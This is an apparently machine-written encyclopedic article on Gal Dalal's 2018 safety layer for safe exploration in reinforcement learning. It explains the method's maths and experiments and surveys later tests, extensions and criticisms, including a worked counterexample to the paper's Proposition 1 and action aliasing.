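# Gal Dalal and the safety layer for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

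## Gal Dalal's career and the problem of safe exploration

Gal Dalal is a researcher in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. He works at NVIDIA Research, the chip maker's research division. AI safety researchers know him best for a method that lets a program learn to control a physical machine without pushing it past its safety limits while it learns. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues called this method a safety layer in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018). The layer is a short calculation that takes each action the program proposes and, if the action looks unsafe, replaces it with the nearest one predicted to respect the limits.

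Dalal took a BSc in electrical engineering at the Technion in Israel, then a PhD there on an IBM fellowship. According to his NVIDIA Research staff page, *Gal Dalal*, he interned at Google DeepMind and IBM Research and won the 2019 best paper award of the AI conference AAAI. He also co-founded Amooka-AI, which later became Ford Motor Company's driving policy team for "L3" automation, the level at which a car drives itself under set conditions and a person takes over on request. The safety layer paper lists him at both the Technion and DeepMind, and all five of his co-authors were at DeepMind, so the work probably grew out of his internship there. NVIDIA Research listed him as a Senior Research Scientist in November 2025 and still did in June 2026.

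Dalal's safety work concerns physical limits on controllers, such as how hot a cooling system may get or how close a vehicle may come to an obstacle. He has no known public position on AI alignment or the wider risks of AI.

### Learning by trial and error

Dalal and colleagues open with the example of a program that controls the cooling of a datacenter. In 2016, DeepMind had announced that it used AI to cut Google's datacenter cooling bill by 40%. At every step, say once a minute, such a program reads its sensors. The readings, which might include temperatures, water pressures and the load on the servers, make up the *state*. The program then sets the pumps and valves, and those settings are its *action*. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps each state to an action. After each action the program receives a *reward*, a single number that could here be the electricity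 saved in that minute.

A pump speed is a real number, so the action space is continuous and contains infinitely many settings. Dalal and colleagues note that if there were only ten, engineers could train a classifier on old data and use it to rule out the unsafe ones. In a continuous space, they need another way to find a safe action.

The program's aim is a high total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Formally, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

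$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The states, the actions, the reward, the discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of an RL problem.

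The program starts without those probabilities. Suppose it has only run the pumps at 80% of full speed. Running them at 60% might save a good deal of electricity or overheat a row of servers, and the program has no data to predict which. It can stay at 80%, or try 60% and learn from the result. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe this exploration-exploitation dilemma as a long-standing obstacle to safety during learning, since RL algorithms typically start with random actions and then improve. Random actions are harmless in a simulator, but in a working datacenter they could destroy equipment before the program has learned anything useful.

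### Limits on the average and limits at every step

The usual way to add safety limits to an RL problem is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the form that most later work uses. Alongside the reward, the designer defines one or more cost functions $c_i$ and a limit $d_i$ for each. A policy is acceptable if its expected discounted total cost stays within every limit:

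$$J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[c_i(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, c_i(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 c_i(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\right] \le d_i .$$

The expectation is an average over everything that might happen under the policy, so it can hide a disaster. Suppose the servers must stay at or below 27 °C. The cost at each step is the number of degrees above 27, and the limit on expected total cost, without discounting, is 5. A policy produces the two episodes below equally often.

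| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode A | 25 °C | 26 °C | 26 °C | 25 °C | 26 °C | 0 |
| Episode B | 24 °C | 25 °C | 35 °C | 26 °C | 25 °C | 8 |

The expected cost is 4, so the policy satisfies the CMDP. In half of all episodes it also heats the servers to 35 °C.

Dalal and colleagues wanted a *state-wise constraint*, a limit that holds at every step. They call each measured quantity that must stay within bounds a *safety signal*, write it $\bar{c}_i(s_t)$, and require

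$$\bar{c}_i(s_t) \le C_i \quad \text{for every signal } i \text{ and every step } t,$$

where $C_i$ is now the limit itself, 27 °C in the example. Episode B fails at step 3 whatever happens in the other episodes. Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three levels: limits that always hold, limits that hold with a stated probability, and limits that the method merely encourages. They put expected-cost limits in the last and weakest group.

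In theory, a designer could rule out violations by setting the expected-cost limit to zero, because the excess over 27 °C is never negative and can average zero only if it is always zero. But a program that has to estimate its expected cost from experience learns that an action causes a violation by taking it, even with a limit of zero. Dalal and colleagues therefore wanted the limits to hold at every step of learning, not only in the final policy.

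### How safe exploration became a named safety problem

Researchers had worked on dangerous exploration since at least 2008, mostly with robots and other physical systems in mind. The topic entered the AI safety agenda in June 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to tie it to real machine learning research. Safe exploration suited that purpose, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls it arguably the most studied of the problems it discusses.

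*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that the standard exploration rules of the time made no attempt to avoid danger. Some picked actions at random, and others treated untried actions optimistically. Engineers often added safeguards by hand, such as programming a robot helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it came too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. A program running a power grid can fail in far more ways, and the paper concludes that hard-coding against each one is unlikely to be feasible. One research direction it recommends is *bounded exploration*, which means letting the program act freely inside a region known to be safe and, given a model of the system, checking whether an action would lead out of it. Dalal's method is close to this suggestion and uses a model learned from data.

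In November 2017, two months before Dalal's paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* again listed safe exploration among the problems of AI safety and offered a set of small grid-based test environments, only one of which measured safe exploration. In November 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a larger test suite in which simulated robots must reach goals or push objects through clutter. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained RL as the standard formalism for the field and cited Dalal's work as the version with a separate constraint for each state.

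Ray and colleagues also addressed an objection from researchers concerned with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its users intend. The objection is that constraints only move the problem, because somebody has to write the cost functions, and a mistake there can make the system unsafe just as a mistake in the reward can. Ray and colleagues replied that developers can learn cost functions from human feedback, as they do rewards, and that a rule against hitting people carries over from one task to the next far better than a reward for assembling widgets. The objection largely doesn't apply to Dalal's setting, because a datacenter operator knows the temperature limit and can measure the temperature, but much of what worries alignment researchers can't be measured this way.

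Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, distinguish safe exploration from safe RL in general by requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, not just the last. They add that the problem disappears where developers have an accurate simulator or a very large dataset, since the program can then learn offline. It remains in robotics and driving, where perfect simulators are rare. They also require a safe action to keep the next state within the limits and leave some way of staying within them from then on. For example, a car one metre from a wall at motorway speed is still within the limits, but no action can prevent a crash.

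Dalal and colleagues concede that their goal may be intractable in general, because in an arbitrary system an action can have effects many steps later. They rely on the fact that, in the machines they have in mind, changing the action for one or a few steps is enough to avoid a violation. Yang and colleagues class the safety layer as a *safety filter*, a module that checks and replaces a policy's actions, and complain that such filters usually confine the program to an unreasonably small region.

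### What was available in early 2018

The simplest option was to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the temperature passes its limit, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose that running the pumps slowly saves electricity worth 1 unit per step and overheats the servers 2% of the time. With a penalty of 20, the expected loss is 0.4 per step, which is less than the 1 unit saved, so the program does best by continuing to overheat the servers. With a much larger penalty, the program may learn nothing. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula gives the right penalty for a desired level of safety before training starts.

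Designers can instead adjust the penalty during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate and raises the fine until the car meets it. Such methods, called Lagrangian or primal-dual, existed before 2018, and Achiam and colleagues acknowledged that they can converge to policies that respect the limits. However, they don't guarantee that the policies tried during training will do so. Dalal and colleagues objected that under any penalty, the program must break the limits often enough for the bad outcomes to affect what it learns, which is a hard objection to answer when the program starts with no knowledge of the system.

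Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, was meant to keep the limits in force throughout training. At each update it looks for a better policy close to the current one, within a maximum distance $\delta$, and accepts only candidates whose estimated expected cost is within the limit. Because the estimate comes from data gathered under the old policy, it can be wrong, and Achiam and colleagues prove how wrong:

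$$J_{c_i}(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d_i + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest average change in expected cost, in any state, from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. That is a worst case, and Achiam and colleagues report that CPO enforced its constraints successfully in simulated robot locomotion. Ray and colleagues later found that it did poorly on Safety Gym compared with Lagrangian methods. The accuracy of the bound did not matter for Dalal's purposes, because CPO limits expected cost and even a perfect version would have allowed Episode B.

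Control theory offered much stronger guarantees. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) built on the *Lyapunov function*, which assigns every state a value that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If every step from inside some region of the bowl leads downhill, the system stays in that region and eventually settles at the bottom. Berkenkamp and colleagues did not know exactly how the system would behave, so they used a statistical model that attaches an error margin to each prediction, and they counted an action as safe only if it led downhill even in the worst case within that margin. Data from safe actions shrinks the margins, which lets the safe region grow. In their simulation, a program learned to balance an inverted pendulum without letting it fall.

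Berkenkamp and colleagues' guarantee holds with high probability, but it requires a rough prior model of the system, a suitable Lyapunov function, a starting policy that is already safe near the target, and behaviour that changes only gradually as states and actions change. They also check that the Lyapunov function decreases over time at each point on a grid of states. At 100 points per variable, a pendulum described by its angle and speed needs 10,000 points, and a plant with ten sensors needs $10^{20}$. Dalal and colleagues objected mainly to the need for knowledge of the specific system, and they doubted that neural networks vary gradually enough for the theory to be useful.

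Some prior knowledge is unavoidable, however. Yang and colleagues observe that without any, a program can discover dangerous actions only by trying them. Dalal and colleagues proposed using knowledge that is easier to obtain. Industrial plants keep logs, but human operators and old control software produced them, and nobody can write down the rule they followed. The established methods for learning safely from past data needed that rule to predict long-term behaviour. Dalal and colleagues used the logs only to learn how far a single action moves a temperature or a distance by the next step.

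## How the safety layer works and what the 2018 experiments showed

The safety layer uses a model, fitted before training starts, that predicts how an action will change each safety signal by the next step.

### Predicting the next reading

The model needs only records of single steps: a state, the action taken in it, and the state that followed. Dalal and colleagues collected theirs by starting a simulated object in a random position and feeding it random actions, for 1,000 episodes per task. For each safety signal they then trained a small neural network $g$ so that

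$$\bar{c}(s') \approx \bar{c}(s) + g(s)^\top a,$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. The network reads the state and outputs one number for each component of the action, namely how much the signal rises per unit of that component. If the action is a pump speed and a valve position, and $g(s) = (-0.5, 0.2)$, then each extra unit of pump speed lowers the next temperature reading by half a degree and each extra unit of valve opening raises it by a fifth of a degree. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded readings.

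The coefficients can depend on the state in complicated ways, but in any one state the prediction is linear in the action. Dalal and colleagues first tried a network that took the state and action together, so it could capture nonlinear effects of the action. It corrected unsafe actions to safe ones, but finding the nearest safe action required a numerical search at every step. The search was slow and unstable, could settle on a poor solution, and needed a hand-tuned penalty weight for every limit. With the linear model, a few multiplications give the nearest safe action.

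This simple formula has no term for changes that happen regardless of the action. When $a$ is zero, it predicts that the signal won't change, which is about right for an object whose velocity the program sets directly. But a spaceship with its engines off keeps drifting towards the wall, even though the formula predicts that its distance from the wall will stay the same.

Dalal and colleagues also found that a more accurate model did not always make a safer layer. When they held one random action fixed for each episode, instead of drawing a new one at each step, the network predicted the signals better but the layer performed worse. They concluded that the variety of the data matters more than the prediction error. A likely reason is that the layer has to compare different actions in the same state, and data from fixed actions contains few such comparisons. This is a problem for the paper's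 motivation, which involves industrial logs, because the operators and software behind those logs seldom try settings at random. Dalal and colleagues left such data to future work.

### Finding the nearest safe action

Call the policy's proposed action $\mu$. The layer looks for the action closest to $\mu$ that keeps every predicted signal within its limit:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \mu \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{c}_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a \le C_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

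This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a squared quantity to minimise and linear limits. If the action has two components, each limit is a straight line across the plane of possible actions, with the permitted actions on one side. A proposal on the permitted side of every line goes through unchanged. If the proposal is on the wrong side of a single line, the shortest way back is at right angles to the line, which is the direction of $g$. The corrected action is therefore $a^* = \mu - \lambda g$ for some number $\lambda$, and it lies exactly on the line, so that $\bar{c} + g^\top(\mu - \lambda g) = C$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives

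$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g^\top \mu + \bar{c} - C}{g^\top g}\right).$$

The top of the fraction is the amount by which the predicted signal would exceed the limit.

Suppose a signal is 0.85, its limit is 0.9, $g = (0.1, 0.05)$ and the policy proposes $\mu = (1, 0)$. The predicted signal is $0.85 + 0.1 = 0.95$, which is 0.05 too high. Since $g^\top g = 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125$, $\lambda$ is $0.05 / 0.0125 = 4$, and the corrected action is $(1, 0) - 4 \times (0.1, 0.05) = (0.6, -0.2)$. The predicted signal is now $0.85 + 0.06 - 0.01 = 0.9$, exactly at the limit. Changing only the first component, to 0.5, would also have met the limit but would have moved the action by 0.5 instead of about 0.45.

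When there are several limits, the layer calculates $\lambda$ for each and applies only the correction for the largest. Dalal and colleagues justify this by assuming that at most one constraint is *active*, meaning that only one limit determines the corrected action. They argue that this is reasonable for an object avoiding obstacles, because usually one obstacle is nearest. They also report that corners caused no trouble in their tests. Where limits overlap, they suggest merging signals, for example by using the distance to the nearest wall instead of two separate distances. Merging two signals in their simplest task gave similar results, but they caution that merging more than a few would need care.

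With this assumption, the layer takes three lines of code, adds almost no computing time, and works with any controller whose actions are continuous.

### The alternative of a full solver

A few months earlier, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) at IBM had published *OptLayer*, a correction step that finds the nearest safe action without assuming that only one constraint is active. It used an iterative solver that typically reached the answer in about 5 rounds, and they set it to run for 10. They tested it on a six-jointed industrial arm with 36 limits on the joints' positions, speeds and torques and 20 limits to prevent collisions. A program read the joint limits from manufacturers' published robot description files, and the researchers built the collision shapes by hand, so none of the limits were learned from data.

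Dalal and colleagues objected that such a solver was hard to implement and required a lot of computation. In this case it added only modest computation time, which Pham and colleagues measured at about 4 milliseconds on a step that already took 60. The more important advantage of Dalal's method is probably that it learns the model from data, because no manufacturer provides a model of how the temperatures in a particular datacenter respond to its valves.

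Unlike the safety layer, OptLayer was also tested on real hardware. The arm learned to reach a target without touching a cake used as an obstacle, and it never hit the cake in six hours of training. In simulation, a policy that learned only from the corrected actions failed to learn the task. One that learned from both the corrected actions and its own proposals, with a penalty for unsafe proposals, reached an average reward of 700 in 3,250 episodes, compared with 5,350 episodes for a policy with no correction.

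Several later groups kept Dalal's quadratic program but dropped the assumption that only one constraint is active at a time. In *SAVER*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021) applied the layer to voltages in an electricity grid, where several points usually reach their limits at once. Their full solver raised the computing time per decision from 9 to 19 milliseconds on a laptop, but the controller acts only every six seconds. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) trained three moving agents to avoid one another. If agent A is too close to B, B is too close to A, so the limits become active in pairs.

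Dalal and colleagues had mentioned another exact method, trying every combination of limits that might be active and keeping the best result. *CALOS* (2026) does this for a small drone. The action is three torques, so at most three independent limits can be active at once, and with five limits there are $1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26$ combinations to try. A computer can check them all in parallel, fast enough to train in thousands of simulated environments simultaneously.

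### A gap in the proof

In Proposition 1 of the 2018 paper, Dalal and colleagues state that correcting for the largest $\lambda$ gives the right answer whenever at most one constraint is active there. This is not quite true, even when the action is a single number. Suppose the policy proposes $a = 1$ and there are two limits, each with the current signal already subtracted.

| | Limit A | Limit B |
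|---|---|---|
| Requirement | $a \le 0.3$ | $0.1a \le 0.04$ |
| $g$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Excess at $a = 1$ | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.7 | 6 |
| Action after correcting for this limit alone | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The nearest action that satisfies both limits is 0.3. There $0.1a$ is 0.03, which is below B's limit, so only A is active and the proposition's condition holds. But B has the larger $\lambda$, so the formula corrects for B and returns 0.4, which violates A.

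The error in the proof is the inference that each inactive limit must have a $\lambda$ of zero because it has room to spare at the corrected action. The inactive limits do have room there, but the formula calculates $\lambda$ at the *proposed* action, and the proposal of 1 breaks B as well as A.

One repair is to also require that the proposal break at most one limit. The original condition is still necessary, because correcting for one broken limit can push the action across another. A better repair is to keep the original condition and rank the limits by $\lambda \lVert g \rVert$, the distance that each correction moves the action. Satisfying every limit requires moving the action at least as far as satisfying any one of them, so if a single limit determines the answer, it must be the one that requires the largest move. In the example, the distances are 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, and the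 layer would correctly return 0.3.

The original ranking also depends on the units of measurement. If B's signal is measured in units a tenth of the size, the requirement becomes $a \le 0.4$, its $\lambda$ falls from 6 to 0.6, and the formula gives the right answer. In a plant that mixes temperatures with pressures, the choice of units could therefore lead to the wrong correction. The 2018 experiments probably avoided this problem because every signal was a distance to a wall, in the same units, so the vectors $g$ should have had similar lengths.

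No published correction of the proposition seems to exist. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extends the layer to limits on total cost. It repeats the condition that at most one constraint is active, as do Chen and colleagues. Some later work includes the missing checks. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) describes a filter with two limits. If the proposed action breaks one limit, the filter corrects for it and then checks the other. If the action breaks both, the filter solves for both together, and if one $\lambda$ is negative, it drops that limit and corrects for the other alone.

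### Weak engines and long braking distances

Even an exact solution of the quadratic program can fail to keep a machine safe, because the program doesn't bound the action and real actuators have limits. Suppose a ship's safety signal is 0.03 over its limit, and full thrust, which counts as 1, lowers the signal by 0.01 per step. The formula then gives a thrust of 3. The engine can deliver only 1, so the signal is still 0.02 over the limit at the next step. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues point out that with limited control a safe action may not exist, even if every earlier action was valid. Their version lets the solver exceed a limit at a large penalty, so it always returns some action.

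The program also looks only one step ahead, so it can let a fast vehicle get too close to a wall to stop. To avoid this, *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) limits the predicted total of future violations instead.

Dalal and colleagues deal with both problems through *slack*, a margin between the limit that the layer enforces and the true one, so that the correction begins early. The designer has to choose a margin that covers both the braking distance and the model's errors. An object moving at speed $v$ with a maximum deceleration of $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. With a deceleration of 0.1, it needs 0.05 units at a speed of 0.1 units per second and 0.2 units at twice that speed, so a fixed margin is enough only if the object stays slow.

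### Two balls and two spaceships

Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on four tasks they designed to resemble industrial systems. In some, the program sets a ball's velocity, and the ball's position responds as a temperature responds to heating. In others, it sets a ship's thrust, and the ship has inertia, like a mass of water in a cooling system or a robot's arm.

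| Task | Action | Safe region | Slack | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-1D | Velocity along a line | Positions from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 30 s |
| Ball-3D | Velocity in three dimensions | A cube with sides of 1 | 0.1 | 30 s |
| Spaceship-Corridor | Thrust of two engines | Between parallel walls 1 apart | 0.05 | 15 s |
| Spaceship-Arena | Thrust of two engines | Inside four walls in a diamond | 0.05 | 45 s |

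In the Ball tasks, a target jumps to a new place every two seconds, and the reward rises from 0 to 1 as the ball approaches it. The ship earns 1,000 points for reaching a fixed target and nothing before that. In all four tasks, leaving the safe region or touching a wall ends the episode.

The learning algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate the total reward they will lead to. Dalal and colleagues ran DDPG on its own, with the safety layer, and with reward shaping, which here meant a penalty for coming near a boundary. They tried six margins between 0.08 and 0.23 for the penalty and kept the best for each task. They ran each version with 10 random seeds. The safety model was much smaller than the policy network, and 10 hidden units were enough for every task.

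With the safety layer, there were no violations in any of the four tasks across all 10 seeds. The penalty left a significant share of episodes ending in a violation at every margin, and the best margin varied by task with no clear pattern.

The layer also sped up learning. DDPG on its own reached a reasonable score in Ball-1D, but in Ball-3D only its better seeds did. Reward shaping improved on that in both tasks, and DDPG with the safety layer learned fastest and scored highest. On the Spaceship tasks, only the version with the layer converged. A ship without it kept hitting walls and starting again before it found the target, and the reward-shaping penalty made matters worse by driving the scores far below zero. A ship with the layer could wander until it came across the target, and then learn the way there. Videos of the ship colour it redder the harder the layer is correcting it. The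 red appears less often as training goes on, which suggests the policy itself was learning to keep away from the walls.

### What the zero covers

The count of zero violations refers to the true limits. The layer enforced tighter limits, leaving some slack so that it could overshoot them without violating the true ones.

The published violation counts also come from evaluation episodes, which Dalal and colleagues alternated with training episodes. They write that the layer prevented violations throughout learning as well. Counts from training could differ, because DDPG normally adds random noise to its actions during training but not during evaluation. Noise added after the correction can push a safe action back over the limit, and Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' version adds it at that point.

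The count also excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions used to build the model, which could end in a violation. Dalal and colleagues compare this to a plant in which a cautious backup controller takes over whenever a reading reaches a conservative threshold, so that crossing the threshold does no damage. In such a plant, the layer's benefit is partly economic, since it reduces how often the inefficient backup has to step in. But a plant without such a backup, or without suitable logs, would have to collect its first data unprotected.

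The experiments also made it fairly easy for the safety layer to outperform reward shaping. Dalal and colleagues varied the margin but kept the penalty at one size per domain, and they did not run OptLayer, constrained policy optimization or a method that adjusts the penalty during training. Because every violation ended the episode, and the ship's reward came only at the target, any method that avoided the walls would have learned much faster. The Ball targets always appeared between 0.2 and 0.8, well inside the region that the layer enforced, so the agent never had to move the ball near a limit to earn a reward. Many industrial controllers do have to operate near a limit to perform well. A cooling system, for example, often saves the most electricity when it runs close to its maximum temperature.

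## How later researchers tested, extended and criticised the safety layer

In 2021 and 2022, two groups outside DeepMind and the Technion tested Dalal's safety layer on new tasks and compared it with stronger methods. It generally reduced constraint violations, but on harder tasks it did not eliminate them as it had in the 2018 experiments.

### Independent tests in 2021 and 2022

Brunke and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested the layer on the *cart-pole*, a cart that moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The cart had to stay within part of the track, and the episode ended if it left. The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. They trained PPO alone, with a penalty for coming near the limit, and with the safety layer, using 10 random seeds and more than nine hours of simulated time. All three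 versions ended up controlling the cart equally well. PPO alone had by far the most violations and PPO with the layer had the fewest, and the layer did not slow learning.

This supports the 2018 result with a different algorithm and simulator, although the task again required only keeping one position between two boundaries. Brunke and colleagues add that the slack needed careful tuning. That could be a problem on a real machine, where an engineer might learn that the slack is too small only when the machine violates a constraint.

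The same laboratory also compared the layer with methods from control theory, which start from a model of the machine. In *safe-control-gym*, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) tested two such methods on the cart-pole. One plans several steps ahead and uses data to correct its model, and the other filters unsafe actions. Although both started with badly overestimated physical parameters, they needed far less training data than PPO with the safety layer to reach a low rate of violations. After enough training, all three were about equally safe. The comparison favours the control methods because the safety layer had to learn everything from data.

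In Yuan and colleagues' other, harder test, a simulated drone had to follow a path that ran partly outside the permitted region, so it could stay safe only by leaving the path. The planning method found a compromise between the two aims, while PPO with the safety layer had difficulty balancing them.

The least favourable results come from Zhang and colleagues, who compared five safe learning methods on six tasks with five random seeds each. All five methods were built on TD3, a refinement of DDPG, the algorithm Dalal used. The table gives the percentage of steps after training that broke a limit. Feasible actor-critic, in the last column, is a Lagrangian method that learns a separate penalty weight for each state.

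| Task | TD3 alone | With safety layer | Feasible actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3% | 12.7% | 1.1% |
| Cart-pole with limits on the pole's angle and speed | 12.9% | 7.0% | 0.02% |
| Drone circling inside a box | 48.4% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| Point robot avoiding hazards | 5.4% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube past an obstacle | 12.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
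| Car in traffic | 3.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% |

The safety layer came last or joint last of the five methods on four of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in its linear model and the fact that it looks only one step ahead.

However, Zhang and colleagues had changed the method in ways that probably hurt it. Their safety signal was 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, where Dalal and colleagues had used a distance. A distance shrinks as the robot approaches a wall, so the model can learn from safe steps how each action affects it. With a signal that stays at 0 until the crash, the model can learn about danger only from crashes. Such a signal also leaves little room for slack, because it is the same one centimetre from the wall as one metre away. Zhang and colleagues chose it on purpose, since designing a graded signal takes knowledge of each task. They also trained the safety model alongside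 the policy instead of beforehand, and did not use its corrections during a warm-up period lasting a fifth of training.

Their results are therefore a reason for caution for anyone who can label states only as safe or unsafe. They apply less to a datacenter with thermometers, the case Dalal and colleagues had in mind.

### Looking further ahead

Zhang and colleagues' own method, the Unrolling Safety Layer, limits the predicted total of future violations. They discount violations by a factor of 0.99 per step and set the limit on the total at 0.1. A violation that is sure to happen 100 steps later adds $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, which exceeds the limit, so the method can start braking long before a crash.

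During training, the method penalises the policy whenever the predicted total exceeds the limit. Then, before each action, the layer makes up to 20 small changes to the proposed action, each in the direction that lowers the predicted total fastest. On the four-legged robot, the penalty alone left violations in 5.1% of steps, the changes alone left them in 38.9%, and the two together left them in 0.6%. A correction step seems to work much better when the policy already proposes something nearly safe. The combined method also kept violations below 1% on the cart-pole, drone, arm and driving tasks. It took about 2.5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.8 for Dalal's layer.

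A *safety critic* is a network that predicts future violations. Brunke and colleagues describe several from 2020 and 2021. One rejects actions with a high predicted chance of failure, and another deliberately overestimates that chance. A third, Recovery RL, switches to a separate policy trained to get out of danger. Safety critics can account for momentum without a hand-chosen braking margin, but they have to learn from failures, and predicting a hundred steps ahead leaves more room for error than predicting one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Recovery RL cut violations to 0.1% on the cart-pole, but on the four-legged robot they were 15.1%, higher than with Dalal's layer.

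Neither safety critics nor Dalal's layer can guarantee safety. Brunke and colleagues place both in the lowest of their three safety levels, among methods that encourage safety, even though Dalal's layer is designed to enforce its limits at every step. The layer learns an approximation of the true limits from data, and there is no known bound on its error that could be used to set a sufficient safety margin.

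Methods that guarantee safety usually rely on an *invariant set* of states. If the machine starts in this set, some controller can keep it there indefinitely, despite any disturbance up to a stated size. Like Dalal's layer, a safety filter can then choose the action closest to the proposed one, but it requires the next state to be in the invariant set.

One way to describe such a set is with a *control barrier function* $B(x)$, which is positive inside the set and zero on its edge. In its simplest form, the filter allows only actions for which

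$$\frac{dB}{dt} \ge -B(x).$$

Suppose a controller sets a robot's velocity directly and $B$ is its distance to a wall in metres. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but only 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres away, so it never reaches the wall. For many machines, the rate of change of $B$ is linear in the action, which gives a quadratic program like Dalal's.

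A valid set or barrier function is hard to find, especially for a machine with many state variables. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing the whole set in advance. They start with a small region around a resting point, where a simple controller provably keeps the machine safe, and train a backup policy to reach that region quickly. At each step, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state. If the simulated machine reaches the region in time without breaking a limit, the current state is safe. The filter then allows only actions that leave the backup policy able to do this again from the next state.

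Yun and colleagues' filter always permits at least one action within the engine's limits, the backup policy's own, whereas Dalal's layer can output more thrust than the engine can produce. The backup policy doesn't need to be proven safe, because the simulation checks it each time. In tests of keeping a vehicle in its lane and of flying a drone with ten state variables through a loop, the method was safe 100% of the time and outperformed every method they compared it with.

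The stronger method's guarantee applies only if the machine responds to each action without randomness and the engineers know exactly how it responds. Dalal's layer needs only records of single steps. The stronger method is probably the better choice for a well-understood drone, but its guarantee would not apply to an old industrial plant with years of logs and no reliable model.

### What the correction hides from the learner

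Another criticism is that, even when its predictions are perfect, the layer can correct different proposals to the same action. In the earlier example, where $g = (0.1, 0.05)$, it corrects both $(1, 0)$ and $(1.2, 0.1)$ to $(0.6, -0.2)$. The machine behaves identically in both cases and earns the same reward, so the learner can't tell from the reward that the second proposal was further from safety. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

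How much it matters depends on how the policy learns. Algorithms such as DDPG and TD3 estimate which small change in the action would increase the reward, and then adjust the policy to propose it. If the algorithm treats the safety layer as the last part of the policy, it has to multiply this estimate by the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposal:

$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial \mu} = I - \frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

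Multiplying this matrix by $(0.2, 0.1)$, the difference between the two proposals, gives zero. So does multiplying it by any other change along $g$, the direction straight towards or away from the limit. The policy can therefore learn to move its proposals along the boundary, but not back inside it.

With a one-dimensional action, the derivative is zero. Suppose the limit is $a \le 0.3$, the best action is 0.1 and the policy proposes 0.5. The layer applies 0.3, and the policy receives no gradient towards a smaller action. It will keep proposing 0.5 in that state unless learning in other states changes its output there.

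The alternative is to treat the layer as part of the environment. The algorithm learns from experience how much reward follows each proposal, without differentiating the layer. A perfect estimate would have the same problem, because aliased proposals all earn the same reward and the estimate would be flat across them. But a neural network's estimate is never perfect, and Markgraf and colleagues argue that its errors can leave enough slope for the policy to keep improving.

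They prove that the best achievable reward is the same either way, and that the two approaches produce identical updates for some algorithms with randomised policies, including A2C. The difference should therefore appear with deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in the same state.

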